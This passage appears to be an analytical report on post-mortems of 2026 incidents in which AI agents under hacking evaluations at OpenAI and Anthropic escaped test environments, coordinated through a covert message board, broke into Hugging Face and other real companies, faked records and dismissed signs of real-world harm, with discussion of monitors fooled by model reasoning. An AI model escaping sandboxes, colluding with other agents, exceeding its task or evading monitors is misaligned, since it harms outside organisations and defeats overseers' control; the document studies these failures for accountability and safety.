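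There is a strong argument for letting a post-mortem stop short of "the model should have refused", because NASA's stopping rule allows for problems that nobody responsible can correct, and at present nobody can fully correct prompt injection. But when a developer knows about a weakness it can't remove, its other decisions matter more. The developer still chose what the model could reach, which actions needed a person's approval, and how quickly its staff would notice misuse. An account that blames the attacker and calls the weakness unavoidable explains why the attacker could manipulate the model, but not why doing so caused so much damage.

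Those decisions may increasingly pass to users. In the same post on Atlas, OpenAI advised people to limit the accounts they leave logged in, read confirmation requests carefully and give the agent narrow instructions. This advice is sensible, but after a successful attack, a developer will often be able to find a user who didn't follow it.

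## How far did the reports on OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion trace its causes?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had no careless customer or outside attacker to blame. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

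The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must develop a working attack that exploits it. Retrieving a short piece of hidden data, called a flag, proves that the attack worked. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to find out what the models could do without them. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service that many test environments shared. They used this service to leave each other messages, and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

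Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its agents.

### From the first disclosure to the full report

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It described the test environment as highly isolated and said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. It didn't mention that staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and a day after connecting its models to the intrusion, it may not yet have linked those earlier events to it. But Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, soon asked the company to share "far more details" so that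 others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table places the July and August accounts on the six causal levels.

| Causal level | 21 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test of hacking ability | The same test, which OpenAI had restarted on 7 July after a security incident |
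| Technical mechanism | "Hyperfocused" models used unknown flaws in the package service and at Hugging Face | Agents also shared discoveries on a message board and took on each other's goals |
| Missed check | OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and needed better monitoring of tests | Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, and three earlier warnings had not ended the tests |
| Training incentive | Not discussed | Training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of bounds |
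| Organisational decision | OpenAI reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability | Staff also let one run continue and later resumed testing, for reasons OpenAI doesn't give |
| Outside pressure | Not discussed | Not discussed |

### What training had rewarded

To find out where the behaviour came from, OpenAI searched millions of records of its models' training and testing. It found agents that had been rewarded for cheating during reinforcement learning. One had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set one. The agent gained full control of its machine and changed the time from there.

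This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The second example is probably more important, because the agent could not have finished the task by the permitted route. OpenAI doesn't create such tasks on purpose, but it trains on too many tasks to ensure that they all work as intended. If the score depends only on the result, a broken task rewards only the agents that cheat. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 agents attempt an ordinary task, 500 might solve it honestly and 10 might cheat successfully, so the cheats would earn about 2% of the rewards. If the task were broken, nobody could solve it honestly, and the same 10 cheats would earn all the rewards.

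The message board also began in training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams using an official messaging tool, and it believes the habit of messaging other agents spread from this training to agents without the tool. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet were open. Leaving them open therefore allowed some bad behaviour and also affected what the model learned.

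ExploitGym then gave the agents another set of tasks that many could not solve. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700). OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason. The two effects are hard to separate because an agent can finish a solvable task and stop, while an agent with an impossible task keeps working long enough to find the board.

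OpenAI wrote that reinforcing this behaviour "may have contributed" to what the research model did in July. That caution is right, because the company did not report retraining the model without the broken tasks or the rewarded shortcuts. In preliminary tests on ExploitGym afterwards, OpenAI found that using the system prompt and surrounding software from its products cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It doesn't say which model it tested, and it had locked the research model away in July, so the tests may have used a different one. Still, the result suggests that the test conditions mattered a great deal, as well as the training.

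### Three warnings and a restart

The technical report also lists several occasions on which OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
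- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed the service, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the flaw they knew about, and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents had regained internet access by the early hours of 8 July, and they set up a new message board the same day.

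According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. Responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May, so detection was only part of the problem. OpenAI writes that its current monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company improved those monitors after learning what happened, so this estimate may overstate how well they would have worked. Even if the estimate is accurate, another alert might not have stopped the tests, which had continued after two alerts from OpenAI's existing tools.

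Ranjit Singh, who studies how organisations oversee AI, suggests in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) that the information was lost because each team could see a different problem. A researcher reading transcripts would see odd model behaviour, a security tool would detect suspicious traffic, and an engineer would see a service going down. Each view suggested its own repair, and nobody had to decide whether the evaluation as a whole was still safe to run.

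OpenAI could test that explanation by publishing what the people involved knew and thought. It doesn't say in its report what the on-call staff based their advice on, who approved the restart, or whether anyone objected. It could have explained these choices without naming anyone, and there are plausible reasons for them. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so on 27 June signs of hacking in the test environment may have looked like the test working normally. On 5 July the responders found and blocked a specific flaw, which is often sufficient grounds for restarting a service. If this is what happened, OpenAI needed a rule for telling permitted hacking from unpermitted hacking, and more careful staff would not have helped much.

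OpenAI explains the gap by saying that its report "focuses on the technical lessons learned" and that it is still reviewing its processes. It writes in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but changes "could" to "should" in the blog post of the same day. Only in the post does it admit that somebody ought to have acted. OpenAI also promises to clarify who may pause a test and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

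### Was OpenAI in a hurry?

A month later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had warned top executives about the security of model tests months before the intrusion. The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

According to a Chinese-language summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), the newspaper saw the emails, in which the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The two said no further safeguards followed. Other staff said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied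 that OpenAI takes every security concern seriously but has realised it needs to improve faster.

This is much better evidence of time pressure than anyone has published about the sycophantic update of 2025, because it includes a specific warning about testing and a reply that gives the release date as the reason for continuing. It also fits a longer history, since Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) dates the first internal concerns about security practices to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

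But the pressure doesn't explain the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. The emails came months earlier, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the intrusion, so no launch date depended directly on that model's results. The pressure may have contributed less directly, by leaving the shared test environment weaker than it should have been for every model that used it. To show this, an investigator would need to find a safeguard that somebody proposed and OpenAI postponed, and establish that it would have stopped the agents. Monitoring the agents' reasoning is an obvious candidate. OpenAI already did this on many of its training runs and for most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations, and it hasn't explained why.

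### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let outsiders study the agents. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI, and spoke to nine researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free access to its models, of which they used roughly $400,000. The team counted about 1,200 participants and over 70,000 messages and files on the board that the agents set up on 8 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

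The investigators' most important finding about causes was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automatic scorer. OpenAI had first reported that they broke in to get the test's solutions. According to METR, however, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

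Storing the answers more securely would therefore not have removed their main reason for the attack. OpenAI's blog post describes the mistaken belief about the scorer. But its technical report, published the same day, presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, so someone who read only the report might well recommend the wrong fix.

The transcripts record what the agents wrote before they acted. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One, quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a few agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

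METR describes weaknesses in the evidence. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that the assistants had lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that agents had made while learning to tamper with their own records. The false entries METR found were all small, obvious tests.

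A bigger limit was the list of seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on, which were mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI asked to add the seventh, which was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. METR concluded that it had, partly because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. Only 22% of tasks had not been solved by any model, but the figures are compatible because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however an agent had obtained it. A task could therefore count as solved even if the intended attack was impossible.

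The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, although METR had included that question in its own proposal for such investigations a month earlier. It also left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property, so nobody outside the company has checked its explanation of what training rewarded. The agreement covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The alert on 27 June and the restart were within the period, but none of the seven questions covered why staff had acted as they did.

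METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. It says this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. It also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data whenever the team found gaps.

The next outside investigators may find staff less willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public can't tell which account is right. Either way, employees who are unsure exactly what they're allowed to share may decide to say as little as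 possible.

### Is "rogue agent" an explanation?

Many news reports said that the agents had gone rogue. Singh objects that this makes the agents' autonomy the cause of the breach and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) extends the objection to the word "misaligned". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue there that a model's outputs result from people's decisions, so the several government inquiries into the intrusion should start with management. They would treat the intrusion as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. Newport, a computer scientist, likewise blames OpenAI, citing its sloppiness, and says that systems in ExploitGym are designed to break into servers.

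The list of warnings supports these critics. If OpenAI had shut down its hacking tests on 27 June, or had not resumed them on 7 July, the same agents would not have broken into Hugging Face that week, whatever their training had taught them. But Nguyen and colleagues make the on-call staff look worse than the evidence justifies. Their timeline attaches METR's figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June, but METR counted these on the later board. Readers may wrongly assume that the staff saw that much activity when they advised against stopping the run. Nobody has published how busy the board was at that point.

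A purely managerial explanation is also incomplete. The instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw in each task's target program, so attacking another company was not part of the test, even if it required the same skills. Some agents refused to take part, though the same safeguards were missing. One wrote of the attack, in reasoning that OpenAI quotes, "clearly unethical. We won't." Such different behavior under similar conditions raises the question of what in the agents' training makes refusal more or less likely.

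Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. The economist Samuel Hammond, whose view Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports, reserves the word for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, and counts this case as mere misbehaviour. Neither definition explains why the agents acted as they did. Calling them "misaligned" without saying more comes close to repeating that they did something their developer did not want. The word helps explain their behaviour only if an investigator can also show what caused the misalignment, as OpenAI tried to do with its evidence about rewards.

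Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company treats the problem as "mostly prosaic", meaning that better security and routine fixes will solve it. The technical report does devote many of its pages to network controls, alerts and isolation. Mowshowitz thinks this misses what is alarming about hundreds of agents organising themselves to attack a company.

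OpenAI's defenders could reply that ordinary measures would have prevented the intrusion. Stopping the tests would have done so, and cutting the agents off from a service with a route to the internet very probably would have too. OpenAI was also less complacent in the August documents than Mowshowitz suggests. In its blog post, it called the incident a "warning shot", named four patterns of misalignment, and warned of a possible loss of control. It had also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

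Mowshowitz's objection is stronger for later models. Better isolation protects outsiders from agents that are inclined to break out, but it doesn't change the inclination, and OpenAI's findings suggest that training had strengthened it. The hundredfold improvement from the company's usual system prompt may not be enough. As a rough illustration, a hundredth of 700 attackers would still be seven, and a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials. Other companies, including Anthropic, have disclosed similar incidents, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's management was the whole cause. It could also mean that several companies run their tests in equally risky ways.

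Both groups of critics want much of the same missing evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the technical report contains no reasoning by OpenAI's employees and almost none by its models. Nguyen and colleagues want to know about the employees' decisions. Those decisions should also matter to anyone worried about alignment, because staff who had taken the message board seriously in May could have stopped the research model from training alongside it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic of the company, told The New York Times that both its weak security and its careless training were at fault, according to 杨. The published evidence fits that view better than either explanation alone.

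### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that collects its updates from July to September, that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". That is a deeper cause than a flaw in a package service, but it still concerns the models and not the people who ran the tests.

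The corrective actions address more levels of cause than the explanation does. OpenAI has moved risky tests into stricter isolation and now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders address the incentive directly, which most of OpenAI's 2025 fixes for sycophancy did not.

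Under one new rule, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run. Whether the rule would have changed the outcome depends on how OpenAI classifies alerts. OpenAI is drawing up escalation triggers that include unauthorised coordination between agents, which should cover a message board.

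OpenAI has also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved the specialists into the teams that build those models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article gives a reasonable argument for the change, that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But by OpenAI's own account, the warnings before the intrusion got lost between teams, and spreading the specialists out could make that more likely.

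The process review is the part of the investigation that could explain the decisions made in June and July. In August OpenAI said the review was unfinished and did not specifically promise to publish the result. The most useful details it could include are the information the on-call staff had on 27 June and the reasons given for approving the restart.

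## How can investigators tell a misconfigured test from a badly trained model?

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests, and it found that its Claude models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic published three accounts of these break-ins between July and September 2026. It mostly blamed the test setup in the first account, but by the last it also blamed the models. Anthropic learned few new facts about the original break-ins in that time, but it changed how it looked for their causes.

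### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents across six runs, all in environments belonging to Anthropic's testing partner Irregular. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

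Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). On this view, the models attacked real systems because they had some reason to think those systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model stopped after recognising a real company.

Anthropic revised its explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but it also identified two forms of misalignment. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It then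 scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real but carried on, often assuming it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, and used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Briefly considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
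| Internal research model | Lost its target when the test shut the machine down, then broke into a company's systems | Ran checks and decided it was in a replica of the internet, but stopped much later on recognising a real company |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then took over an outsider's machine | Rarely considered that the machine might be unrelated to the test |

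The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, and it tried seven more times after the command for doing so failed. The broken command is evidence of a misconfigured test, and the attempts to quit count somewhat in the model's favor, although it still attacked a stranger's machine.

Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to excuse. It wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as evidence that the setting was staged. To open a PyPI account, it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When 15 outside systems installed the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

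To measure the bias, Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions included a clear statement that the system was real. That gap probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies were given none of the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet access. A model given that statement should require stronger evidence that the system is real.

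But enough evidence should still convince the model. Suppose that after reading the false statement, it sees a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each new clue is three times as likely on the real internet as in a replica. After five independent clues it should put the chance at 71%, and after ten at 99.8%. In practice the clues aren't fully independent, because a good replica would reproduce many of them together, so the model would need more of them. Still, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so the false statement can explain its early doubts much better than its later ones.

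The newest model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each further ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would more likely than not stop within about 130 actions. If its decisions depended heavily on one another, it might have continued much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

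### Changing the model, then changing the test

Another incident helps to separate the test from the model. OpenAI's models mistakenly got internet access in one of Irregular's tests and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A different company had trained these models, yet they did almost the same thing as Opus 4.7, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the supply of tests rather than to four separate model failures.

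The second case involved the same model in a different test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. Axios reports that it had also created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain what it did. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called this behaviour severe.

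Both comparisons are imperfect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may share flaws because both companies have trained on broken tasks, and AISI can disable the filters that normally block hacking. But together, the comparisons suggest that the test and the model both contributed.

If the test alone was at fault, Anthropic and Irregular could fix it by sealing the environment, watching runs as they happen and writing clearer prompts. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher who was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to monitor tests in real time, confirm that each challenge can be solved, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false.

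These measures would help with any model, but they would not make Mythos 5 less reckless. In simulated software jobs unrelated to hacking, it tried to break out of its test environment in 59% of runs. Its biased reasoning also weakens one of the safeguards. An existing Anthropic monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer that accepted the July explanation would have had little reason to look for this weakness.

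### A suspected cause in training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, between the other two accounts, was the first to treat the incidents as partly a failure of alignment. It proposed that the behaviour came from training tasks that a model could cheat on, or could not complete without cheating.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, flagged over 10% of the tasks it was using, and reinstated them only after they were fixed. Some flawed tasks still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm. Letting production outpace vetting is an organisational cause, but Anthropic doesn't say what drove the pace or who could have slowed it.

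Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that the company knew were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore make it willing to attack outsiders. It is less clear that this happened to Mythos 5, which was one of the eight ordinary models.

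### Rerunning an incident with one change

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the name "model forensics" for investigating why a model did something harmful. It defines misalignment narrowly, as a model knowingly going against the user's intent. If the model didn't realise it was causing harm, it made a mistake. A simple filter that holds destructive actions for approval may be enough for a confused model, but a model acting deliberately would look for a way around it.

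The post lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 seemed deceptive when it made up search results after testers gave it defamatory material about Anthropic. The model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore.

The main method is to rerun a case with one circumstance changed. In one study, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small code change, but many existing errors blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors, as expected if it was avoiding the work. The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after bypassing the block, so they found laziness but no substantial evidence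 of misalignment. They said they could easily be wrong, because the model may have suspected a test.

When Anthropic used the same method on Opus 4.7, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record that showed the business was years old barely changed the rate (67%). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a direct instruction to stay out cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, so a prompt that stated the limits of the exercise might well have prevented this incident.

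Mythos 5, by contrast, hardly changed its actions when given stronger evidence that the internet was real. Adding this evidence just before the model committed to the PyPI plan raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Clearer prompts would probably help less with this model, particularly in runs lasting many hours.

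These results make it hard to place Mythos 5 on either side of the forensics distinction. It never clearly wrote that it was attacking real people and would continue anyway. But it passed over evidence that it could recognise in isolation, so calling this a mistake seems too generous.

Reruns have limits. A rerun that starts partway through gives the model a long record of its own hacking to continue. Investigators also need the original transcript and files. They can't restore live websites to their earlier state, so Anthropic had another Claude model simulate the websites' replies. A rerun can show which circumstances mattered without showing how training made the model respond to them as it did.

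### Why the model's own reasoning isn't enough

Anthropic's July explanation relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis. Written reasoning can leave out what drove an action, and this may be more likely in the models whose reasoning Anthropic accidentally scored during training.

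Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle whether the test or the training was at fault, because the wording of the question alone can apparently change the answer. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, the model admitted the possibility in 13% of answers. That rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note.

Researchers can also look for signs of a belief in the model's internal activity. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions, but at 44 of them (19%), an interpretability tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool's plain-language descriptions sometimes contain fabrications, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

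### Comparing versions from different stages of training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If a behaviour is absent from an early checkpoint and common in a later one, something in the training between them probably strengthened it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later checkpoints were more likely to follow the grader.

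Because the two wishes conflict, this comparison is more informative than a count of bad behaviour. If later versions were only better at acting on what they had been taught, they would have no obvious reason to favour the grader. But the trend is still a correlation. Many things change together during a training run, so comparing checkpoints can't identify which task or reward was responsible. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's finding that its agents probed for weaknesses more often as training went on.

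Anthropic's own comparison mostly found improvement. On a 1-to-10 scale, where 10 is the most biased, Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in the run. In simulated capture-the-flag tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape test environments (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). These models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so their improvement doesn't confirm any one explanation of what went wrong.

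Biased reasoning alone can't explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse than Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on the scale, better than several older models, including Opus 4.6, yet Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the simulated runs. Recklessness or greater skill may account for the difference. Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand why the bias appeared so severe in the Mythos 5 incident.

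### Searching the training records

Investigators can also look for the same behaviour in training transcripts and check whether it was rewarded. OpenAI used this method to help trace ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, but it could search for a distinctive word. Anthropic was looking for a style of argument, so it had to use other models to recognise it.

In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway". The episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved using a computer or website, and some of those tasks were broken and had no proper solution. The model was right that it was in a simulation during training, and it may have learned to assume the same whenever it was unsure.

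Such episodes became less common as training went on, so Anthropic reasonably infers that its training was not consistently rewarding them. But a few broken tasks could have kept rewarding the behaviour even as the overall rate fell. Anthropic could check for this by comparing the scores of answers that used the excuse with those of other answers to the same task, as OpenAI did for goblins, but it doesn't report having done so.

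Training data may also cause a behaviour without containing examples of it. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that discuss a model's tendency to cheat, without demonstrating it, can make the model cheat more or less often. A search for examples of cheating would miss those documents.

### Retraining the model

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect data or reward. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 Instant, and the result counts against the idea that accidentally scoring the model's reasoning had made that reasoning less informative.

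Anthropic's version of the experiment added data instead. The company started from a checkpoint halfway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained a second version with more alignment tasks. In one type of alignment task, Anthropic makes an ordinary job impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts failure. The average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the halfway point. It fell to 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and to 2.8 in the version with the extra tasks.

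Because the two versions shared all their earlier training, this is good evidence that the extra tasks reduce bias. It doesn't identify where the bias came from, since the tasks could reduce a bias that their absence didn't cause. Bias scores were already higher at the halfway point than at the end, so whatever produced the bias had probably done so by then. Anthropic doesn't report replaying the PyPI incident with the improved version, which would have tested the fix more directly.

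The experiment also led Anthropic to re-examine an earlier decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early alignment tasks and one without. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose the second version because staff found it much more usable and the company worried that the alignment tasks made the model lazy. It now calls leaving out the tasks "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

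Anthropic explains what it knew and why it made the choice, though not who made it. OpenAI has disclosed less about its decision to restart testing in July. The two versions also differed because Anthropic had penalised the second for asking unnecessary questions. That penalty might have made the model less inclined to check whether it had permission to attack something, but Anthropic doesn't report testing the penalty's effect separately.

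Retraining a frontier model to test one hypothesis is expensive, and one run may not be enough when results vary from run to run. Causes can also combine, so an investigator with five suspect sets of tasks would need 32 versions of the model to try every combination. Retraining from a checkpoint saved halfway through saves money, but the model keeps whatever it learned before that point. Smaller models are cheaper still, though they may not behave like the large one.

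Fixing a problem takes much less work when it is caught during training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. It discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

When full retraining is too expensive, investigators can combine weaker pieces of evidence, provided the pieces don't share the same flaw. The case for a training cause is strong if training rewarded the behaviour, and the behaviour grew while the reward was in use and weakened without it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic found related behaviour in training, but that behaviour became less common over time, and nobody has reported retraining the model without the broken tasks. Those tasks are a plausible cause, but the published evidence doesn't clearly make them a "probable" one in NASA's sense. Anthropic says it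 could not identify a single root cause.

### What METR has published so far

In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The terms are broader than those OpenAI gave METR's staff for their six days on site. The initial period is eight weeks, METR can read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

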